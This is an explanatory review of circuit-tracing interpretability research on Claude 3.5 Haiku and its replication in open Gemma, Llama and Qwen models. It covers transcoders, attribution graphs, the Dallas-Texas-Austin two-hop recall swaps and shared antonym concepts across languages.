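# Replicating Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit findings on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models

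## Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits and the open tools for finding them in other models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic published two long papers on how language models work internally. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method for tracing the internal steps that lead from a single prompt to the model's next word. Researchers call such a set of steps a circuit, and the field that studies circuits is mechanistic interpretability. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Haiku. It reported, among other things, that the model recalls some facts by way of an intermediate fact, and that it can hold candidate rhymes before it starts a line of verse.

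Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Haiku experiments, because the company does not publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Outside researchers can instead look for the same circuits in models whose weights anyone can download, chiefly Gemma (from Google), Llama (from Meta) and Qwen (from Alibaba). If they find a circuit in these models too, language models probably tend to learn it. If they don't find it, the circuit may be peculiar to Haiku, only larger models may learn it, or the tools may have missed it.

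### The parts of a transformer

All of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks) and outputs new tokens one at a time. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, a vector that depends only on the token. Each layer then changes the stream only by adding to it, so what an early layer adds can still affect a much later one.

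A layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads does two separable things. It computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, and it copies a transformed version of the information at those positions into the current one. The other half, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream. Normalisation steps rescale the stream along the way. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

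Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to identify circuits neuron by neuron. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

### Features and transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues therefore work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as "Texas". To find features, they train a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate an MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had explored this approach in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* as a way to trace circuits through MLP layers, which is difficult because an interpretable feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

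The general form is short. Write $h$ for the input to the MLP layer. The transcoder computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

and training pushes $\hat{y}$ towards the true output of the MLP layer. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $f$ keeps activations from going negative. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind an open library of the same name, note that $z$ often has 32 times as many entries as $h$, or more. Training also limits how many of them are active at once, either with a penalty or through the choice of $f$. The result is a large dictionary of which only a small part is in use on any given token. A person can then label a feature by reading the snippets of text that activate it most and the output tokens that it makes more likely.

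A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates one MLP layer at a time, so a model with 26 layers needs 26 of them. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the type that Anthropic used on Haiku, has features that read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of the MLP layers from there to the end. The imitation of layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all the features at or below it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

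where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$.

The difference shows when a model carries the same concept through many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", PLTs produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. In a sample pair of graphs from Ameisen and colleagues for one prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT. For another prompt, they report a replacement score of 0.37 with PLTs and 0.61 with a CLT. This score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to unexplained error.

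Shorter paths are easier to read but not always more accurate. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the CLT graph showed none of this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a toy model with a known circuit in which CLTs could rewrite a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps. The usual sparsity penalties encouraged the rewrite. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that PLTs and CLTs sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models, which makes it harder to tell whether a model recalls a fact in one hop or two.

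### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how strongly features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues explain how to build one, using an 18-layer research model as their example. They gave the model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it correctly continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model could not have memorised the acronym.

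They first replace every MLP layer with the transcoder's approximation of it. On its own, this replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of a test set that excluded easy tokens. That is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so they adapt the replacement to the prompt. They run the original model once on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold these fixed. They also measure the difference between the true MLP output and the approximation at each layer and position, and add it back as a constant. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute it in the same way.

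Freezing attention and normalisation makes the arithmetic simple. What lies between one feature and the next is now linear, and the direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads. The direct effects that arrive at a feature sum exactly to its input before the activation function. One backward pass from a target gives the effects of everything upstream of it. Input tokens, features and error nodes can all be sources. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one simply stops there.

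The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1, which gives a matrix $A$. The sum $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$, which equals $(I - A)^{-1} - I$, gives the influence of every node on every other over paths of all lengths. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This cuts the nodes roughly tenfold and the edges roughly 500-fold.

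Hundreds of nodes may still be left, and the researchers use their own judgement to group related ones. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", three separate features were active on the word "Digital", for different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three features into one supernode. They tried to automate this grouping but found no method that covered everything they needed. The simplified graph has a path from each of the acronym's three words to features for its initial in the right position, and from there to a "say DAG" feature and the logit.

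All of this describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. The researchers tested this by changing features in the original model. In the acronym case, they flipped the sign of each supernode's activations. Suppressing the features for one word lowered the activations of the features for its initial, and the "say DA_" features became less active when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed, as the graph predicted. More broadly, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer downstream of a change but much worse many layers downstream.

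In these tests with a CLT, Lindsey and colleagues apply a change over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs within that range at the values they have set, a technique they call constrained patching. Inside the range, the effects on other features automatically agree with the graph. They therefore seem right to treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

The method's largest limitation is that it freezes attention patterns, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but not how the model located that word. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases where this makes the graph essentially useless. Newer tools have begun to supply the missing information.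 In April 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, offered graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that also list which pairs of features led one position to attend to another.

Error nodes are the other common obstacle, especially on unusual text, where transcoders imitate the model least accurately. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from.

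### Steering, patching and probing

Attribution graphs are good for finding hypotheses that nobody had thought of. Simpler tools can then test those hypotheses, and several of the groups that followed up the Haiku findings did not draw any graphs.

Steering means changing chosen features, or adding a direction to the model's activity, and observing how the output changes. Activation patching means copying internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another to test what that activity causes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on internal activity to see whether a piece of information can be read from it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it requires steering or patching.

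### What Lindsey and colleagues studied in Haiku

Anthropic trained a CLT for Haiku with 30 million features in total. Ameisen and colleagues report that about 235 features were active on an average token and that the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. By that measure, error nodes accounted for just over a fifth of the MLP activity.

The case studies include two-step recall, rhyming verse, shared concepts across languages, addition, hallucination, refusal, and reasoning that does not match the model's written explanation. In each, the team drew graphs, grouped features by hand, and then intervened in the real model. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

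"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The paper describes these cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context, with no guarantee that it operates beyond it.

If someone draws a graph for a Gemma model on one prompt and finds nothing, that is very little evidence about Gemma. The same thing would happen on most prompts in Haiku, even with a much larger transcoder and the method's inventors doing the analysis. A success also needs some discounting if somebody picked the prompt because it works.

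### The open tools

Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open version of the method, on 29 May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in the company's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Ameisen and Lindsey co-wrote the Haiku papers and also guided work on this first tool for checking them.

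Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built the web interface.

The library takes a model and a ready-made set of transcoders, computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for annotation and lets the user change features and rerun the model. It does not train transcoders, so which circuits people can look for depends on which transcoders exist. At launch it covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (the "B" stands for billions of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size) with PLTs only. The Gemma PLTs came from Gemma Scope, an earlier Google DeepMind project. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced support for CLTs that August, together with graphs for Qwen3 4B. By November 2025 Hanna and colleagues listed the following:

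| Model | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes, in two sizes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | yes | none listed |

The larger of the two Gemma CLTs has 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as Haiku's. The compute needed for training partly explains why the open CLTs started small. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844 hours. Using finished transcoders takes far less compute. For Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory, which Google's free Colab service provides. They recommend up to 40 GB for larger models.

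The *circuit-tracer* package page (2026) now also lists PLTs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. But most of the replications used the models in the table.

Other groups wrote their own code. EleutherAI released a separate graph library called Attribute, which supports CLTs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, rebuilt the method for GPT-2 Small and tested it on a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood, which was completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports features that clearly promote larger numbers, along with unexpected features for odd and even numbers. But some of the strongest features promoted much the same years regardless of the starting year, unlike the neurons in the earlier analysis. The method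 evidently works outside Anthropic's code, though it may divide a computation differently from older methods.

*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (August 2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, is a joint report from researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. It states that the new implementations "reproduced many of the findings" of the Haiku study. The graphs were generally sensible, though they had some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. The behaviours and mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, and work on larger models was still under way. CLTs generally beat PLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but PLTs were not dramatically worse, which is somewhat reassuring for the Qwen results. The report also notes that error nodes are often so prevalent that the important circuits can't be traced, and that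 transcoders can lose the geometry with which a model represents numbers.

### Four levels of replication

"Reproduced" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together. The cases that follow use four levels:

1. The model gives the right answer.
2. The expected intermediate features appear inside it.
3. Changing those features changes the output as predicted.
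4. The same mechanism holds over many prompts.

A model that fails at level 1 gives a researcher nothing to trace, and small models fail there quite often.

Level 2 is weaker than it looks, both when a feature is found and when one is missing. People can mislabel the features they find. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When a feature is missing, the model may still represent the concept in a form that the transcoder never learned.

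Level 3 evidence is causal, but the experimenter chooses the strength of the intervention and which layers to change. A strong enough intervention will disrupt almost any answer, so the output should change to the specific word predicted, for example from one state's capital to another's. A group without a transcoder can also reach this level by steering with a direction or patching a block of activity instead of using labelled features.

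Level 4 is the hardest to reach with attribution graphs because each graph covers one prompt. The joint report calls the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. Merging graphs is also difficult because transcoders tend to split a concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve. Researchers who want level 4 therefore often use steering, patching or probes over a whole dataset. Much of the Haiku study examines hand-picked cases and stops at level 3, so an open-model experiment that reaches level 4 can establish more about Gemma or Llama than Anthropic's paper did about Haiku.

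## Multi-hop recall: from Dallas to Texas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, or hops: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might take the same two steps internally, or it might go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two appeared together so often in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues used this question as their introductory example, and several later groups started from it too.

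### Two routes in Haiku

Haiku's graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. Both "Texas" and "say a capital" then feed a "say Austin" group. In the shortcut, the "Dallas" features feed "say Austin" directly.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group at a time in the real model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely changed "say a capital", and Haiku output the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. So Haiku seems to determine the state separately from which fact about it is requested.

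They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku then output "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, and those that are not US states needed a stronger intervention. The researchers suggest that features for these places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

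### One swap in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma 2 2B, using the CLT with 2.5 million features. They drew graphs for Dallas and Oakland and picked out the Texas and California features by hand. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features at the "Dallas" token by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. They confined the change to layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all of the altered features to have an effect. The model's five most likely next tokens changed as follows:

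| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

It is unclear which prompt produced these numbers. The text and the caption give "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the heading of the probability chart gives "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The first wording fits better with the second most likely token, "not", which follows "is" naturally but hardly ever follows "in". A smaller discrepancy is that the paper describes a CLT graph, while Neuronpedia lists the public graph that the paper links to under per-layer transcoders. Neither discrepancy casts much doubt on the swap, but reproducing the 0.441 exactly may require trying more than one set-up.

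In that public graph, the "Texas" group consists of six features on the token "Dallas", spread from layer 4 to layer 20. Readers can try the suppression half of the experiment in a browser, and Neuronpedia's *Graph Updates* demonstrates it on two steps of this chain.

This is level 3 evidence, but it covers exactly one pair of cities.

### 2,450 swaps in the same model

A person may need about two hours to label one graph, which is why studies that label by hand rarely cover more than a few prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) automates the labelling. A separate language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original one, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records which tokens each feature responds to across these probe prompts and uses fixed rules to turn the pattern into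 a label. For example, one feature looked like a detector for the word "is" on the original prompt. On the probes it also fired on "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital", so the program labelled it "say capital".

For the Dallas prompt, the program sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The public hand-labelled graph has 21 features in five groups.

Birardi and Paulo took one city from each of the 50 states and tried to change the model's answer from that state's capital to each of the other 49, for a total of 2,450 swaps. They sorted the labelled features into city, state and capital groups, and tried swapping all seven combinations of these groups. In each swap, they multiplied the original state's features by −2 and amplified the target's, first by a factor of 20, then by other factors if that failed. They counted a swap as a success if the target capital appeared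 in the model's continuation, under fairly lenient text-matching rules, which is an easier standard than making it the most likely next token.

With the best combination and strength for each pair, 72.8% of the swaps succeeded. Swaps using random features, matched for number and layer, succeeded 0.7% of the time (another table in the paper gives 4.6%). Swaps using the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels, succeeded 4.2% of the time, so the labels evidently capture something real about the features.

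But 72.8% is not the rate at which replacing the state changes the answer. The capital features stand for the answer itself, and amplifying "say Sacramento" should produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model normally reasons by way of California. The state features alone are the real test of the middle step, and they succeeded 24.1% of the time. The same comparison is possible for three other kinds of two-hop question that Birardi and Paulo tried:

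| Question | Swaps | Best combination | Middle step alone | Answer alone | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 24.1% (state) | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 63.3% (book) | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 9.1% (company) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% (painter) | 6.7% | 1.1% |

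The middle step matters a lot for questions about books but hardly at all for questions about paintings, where the painter's features did no better than random ones. Even within one small model, success on one kind of two-hop question doesn't reliably predict success on another.

The figures for a single group are probably too low, though, because they appear to come from the default amplification factor of 20. Most successful swaps in the search over strengths needed a factor closer to 2.4 or 6.9. For the state capitals, searching for a better strength raised the success rate with all three groups from 31.4% to 43.1%. Too high a factor can also make the output incoherent. A swap from Ohio to Oklahoma worked at a factor of 5, but at 20 it made the model begin its answer with a fragment of program code.

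In another failure, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the state from Vermont to Kansas, and the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not the capital. The first hop had moved to the new state, but the second did not reach its capital, perhaps because the "Kansas" features represented cities in Kansas.

They also compared their automatic labels with the human ones, with Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point. The automatic labels worked for 40 states and the human labels for 38, although the human version amplified only about four features at a time. The two results may not be fully comparable, because the human-labelled graph seems to use a different set of transcoders.

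They also found that Dallas and Oakland, the pair that both Lindsey and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues used, are unusually well matched. In Gemma, the graphs for the two cities share 119 features that have the same label in both and account for about half of the total influence in each. The pair ranks at roughly the 93rd percentile among pairs of states for this kind of overlap, so a swap between them is presumably easier than most.

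The two graphs also share 15 features that the program labelled "say Austin" in one and "say Sacramento" in the other. These features are probably closer to "say a state capital", so a label based on the Dallas graph alone would be too narrow.

### The same chain in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the Dallas chain in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without using a transcoder. They wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

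For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 influential neurons. Another language model had already written a description of each one. The researchers chose 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in Haiku.

They call the match striking, and it is, given the different model and units. Some caution is needed because they knew Haiku's groups beforehand and chose 23 neurons out of 257. The labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the latter could just as well belong to the "Texas" group. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

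The researchers then scaled each group by factors between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes were consistent with the groups' labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named capitals, but of other states. Haiku did the same when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas". But the "Texas" group has only two neurons, and this test covers one question. Arora and colleagues did not report a success rate for swapping one state for another, so there is no figure to compare with the 24.1% for Gemma.

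Across all 50 questions, they tested the end of the chain by scaling the most influential "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, between zero and twice its normal activation. In most examples, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The state's name was evidently available to the model as it computed its answer, but this test doesn't show whether the model used it to find the capital.

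### Neurons in place of transcoder features

Arora and colleagues make a broader argument than the Dallas example, which is that neurons are more useful for circuit tracing than most researchers believe. They say earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons for two reasons.

The first concerns where to measure. Earlier work measured "neurons" at the output of the MLP layer, after the layer has mixed them together. Arora and colleagues measure activations inside the layer, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the model more likely to keep different information in different neurons.

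The second concerns how to score a neuron's importance. They use a method called RelP, which works much like the calculation behind attribution graphs but also freezes the nonlinear part of each MLP layer. The score of a neuron $v$ on an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the quantity to explain. For the capitals questions, $m$ was the sum of the five highest logits, and the researchers kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of it.

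They tested the method on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". They kept only the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit left intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged out. A score of 1 means the circuit alone produces the same average preference for the right verb as the whole model. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference.

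Neurons therefore did as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a model's activity at one place instead of reproducing what a layer does. Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion.

Unlike transcoder features, neurons need no additional training, and because they are parts of the model itself, there is no reconstruction error and there are no error nodes. The "Texas" neurons that Llama uses for the Dallas question therefore can't be an artefact of a badly trained transcoder.

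The case for dropping transcoders is weaker, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not CLTs. Small circuits can also be hard to read. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the automatic descriptions need to improve. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours on Gemma 2 2B, used steering tests on raw neurons and similarly found that sparse features help but aren't necessary for limited causal experiments. For now, neurons seem useful for finding which parts of a model matter, but less useful for working out what those parts mean.

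### Whether the answer depends on "Texas"

The experiments show that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represent the state, and that altering this representation can change the answer. They do not show how much the answer depends on the representation in a run without interventions.

In the Gemma swaps, random features removed the original answer 83.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the labelled features. If a model stops answering "Austin" when certain features are suppressed, that is therefore only weak evidence about what those features do.

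Even a successful swap does not rule out the shortcut. Suppose that the Texas features contribute $t$ to the logit for "Austin", the direct route from Dallas contributes $s$, and the two add up. Setting the Texas features to zero leaves $s$, while multiplying them by −4, as Hanna and colleagues did, leaves $s - 4t$. If the shortcut supplies three-quarters of the normal total, then $s = 3t$ and the total is $4t$. Zeroing the Texas features lowers the total only to $3t$, and "Austin" might well remain the top answer. Multiplying them by −4 lowers it to $-t$, which removes all support for "Austin".

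Real models are less tidy, but the same point applies. An intervention at −4 would succeed whether the model relied mainly on Texas or mainly on the shortcut, and setting California features to 10 times their normal value makes success even more likely. These experiments show that the state can determine the answer, but not that the answer normally depends on it.

A gentler test would set the Texas features to zero and measure how much of the preference for "Austin" remains. But the transcoder will have missed some of the model's information about Texas, so the remainder would include the effect of that information as well as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Either could explain why "Austin" kept a probability of 0.087 in Hanna and colleagues' swap. The direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" in Haiku's graph is also uncertain, because CLTs can sometimes merge two steps into one.

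Comparing cities within a state would help show whether the shortcut comes from the city and capital appearing together in training data. If it does, the shortcut should be strong for Dallas and weak for a small Texas town rarely mentioned with Austin. Birardi and Paulo had only one city per state, so their data can't test this.

There is better evidence that models handle the subject of a question separately from the relation it asks about. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used SAEs to find groups of features for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city". Removing either kind changed the models' outputs in predictable ways. The task was one-step recall, from a country to its capital, so the result supports the second hop of the Dallas chain but doesn't test the first.

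### What small models know

Gemma 2 2B shows that a model of about 2 billion parameters can have a usable "Texas" step. The experiments provide little evidence about how the mechanism changes with size, because each group studied a single open model with its own tools and measure of success, and Anthropic has not published Haiku's size.

They also don't say how often the small models get such questions right to begin with. Hanna and colleagues report a probability of 0.441 for "Austin". Birardi and Paulo report 0.301 on nearly the same prompt, possibly with the instruction-tuned version of the model. In both cases, more than half of the probability went to other tokens, though some of those, such as "the", could still have led to a correct answer.

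Swaps hardly ever worked when the target state was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. Birardi and Paulo think this is probably because Gemma often fails to rank those states' capitals first even without a swap. If so, some swaps failed because Gemma can't reliably recall the capital, and those failures aren't evidence for or against two-step reasoning. A fairer success rate would count only the pairs for which Gemma answers both original questions correctly.

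## Shared concepts across languages

A model that answers the same question in several languages might use a separate circuit for each language or one circuit for all of them. To find out which Haiku uses, Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, Haiku used mostly the same features for the concept of smallness and for the operation of finding an opposite, but separate features for the language of the answer.

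### The opposite of "small" in Haiku

The three graphs have the same broad layout. Features on the word "small" (or "petit", or "小") represent small size, and features on the last token represent the request for an antonym. Together they activate "say large" features, which aren't specific to any one language. Other features track the language of the prompt. Some, for example, respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and make the French word a more likely answer.

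Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. Haiku therefore represents much the same concepts in each language, though the features that most influence the answer vary.

The researchers then replaced one part at a time. When they swapped the antonym features for synonym features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each original prompt. When they swapped the size features for heat features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. When they replaced the language-detecting features in the first few layers, it gave the same answer in a different language.

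The first two swaps are the best evidence of shared concepts, because features from an English prompt had the same effect in French and Chinese. The synonym swap, though, began to work only at about four times the features' normal activation, and the researchers used six times.

The graphs also don't show how "small" becomes "large", which is the central step. The antonym features seem to make this change by altering where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs can't show.

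### Overlap between translated paragraphs

Three prompts about one word say little about how much languages share in general. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed the intersection over union:

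$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A \cup F_B|}$$

where $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of features active on the two versions. If each version activates 600 features and 300 of these are the same, the score is 300/900, or one-third. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline, since some features respond to almost any text.

The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller Anthropic model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, two pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

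This comparison is one of the few direct tests of scale in the original work, but it includes only two models. They may differ in training data as well as size, and each needs its own transcoder, so a higher score could also come from a better transcoder.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found in *Circuits Updates* that the measured overlap rises with the length of the text. Longer passages might collect more activations unrelated to meaning, or the model might build up a fuller representation as it processes more text.

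To distinguish these explanations, they compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, even though they weren't longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first ones. Both results favour the second explanation, so the measure seems to track meaning. But a score from short prompts isn't comparable with one from whole paragraphs.

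### One Spanish prompt in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues looked for the same separation of concept and language in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope PLTs instead of a CLT. Their prompt was "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the model continues with "baloncesto", Spanish for "basketball".

The graph has separate groups of features for basketball and Spanish. Basketball features appear on the name "Jordan" as early as layer 1. The group labeled "Spanish / non-English text" has 13 features, all on the last token and between layer 17 and the final layer, 25. The model thus seems to retrieve the sport early and determine the language late, much as the Haiku results would suggest.

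To test the Spanish group, the researchers set its features to −2 times their original values at every position except the special start-of-text token, and continued to do so while the model wrote a continuation. This changed the continuation from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics".

The output kept the sport but changed language, so at least on this prompt the model can stop using Spanish and still retain the concept. (Jordan never played for the Celtics, so the intervention may have made the output less accurate.) This is level 3 evidence, but narrower than the evidence for Haiku. Hanna and colleagues turned Spanish off without swapping in another language, and they did not report the reverse test of changing the sport while keeping the Spanish. They also show only one sampled continuation from each condition.

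The example also doesn't show what share of Gemma's features are common to several languages. The library's other demonstrations don't show this either. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists the 15 hand-labelled graphs in the Gemma demo, and only four have non-English prompts: the Jordan question and a question about the seasons, each in French and Spanish. None uses a language with a different script, where Haiku differed most from the smaller model.

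### Fifty-four antonym prompts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym task using neurons instead of transcoder features. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages, including Russian, Hindi and Arabic.

They then searched for neurons whose influence on the answer depended on one property of the prompt. For example, a neuron that encodes "hot" should have a higher attribution score on the nine prompts about "hot" than on the other 45. For each neuron, they measured the probability that a random prompt with the property gets a higher score than a random prompt without it. A neuron at 0.5 is uninformative, and they examined neurons at 0.9 or above, or 0.1 or below.

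| Property | Neurons found | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | hundreds | throughout, with a large peak in the final layers |
| Word, such as "hot" | tens | early and middle layers |
| Scale, such as temperature | tens | middle layers only |

The temperature neurons distinguish "hot" and "cold" from the other words in all nine languages, so they are good candidates for shared concepts. One neuron in layer 14 separated the two groups perfectly, and its automatic description mentions the symbol for degrees Celsius.

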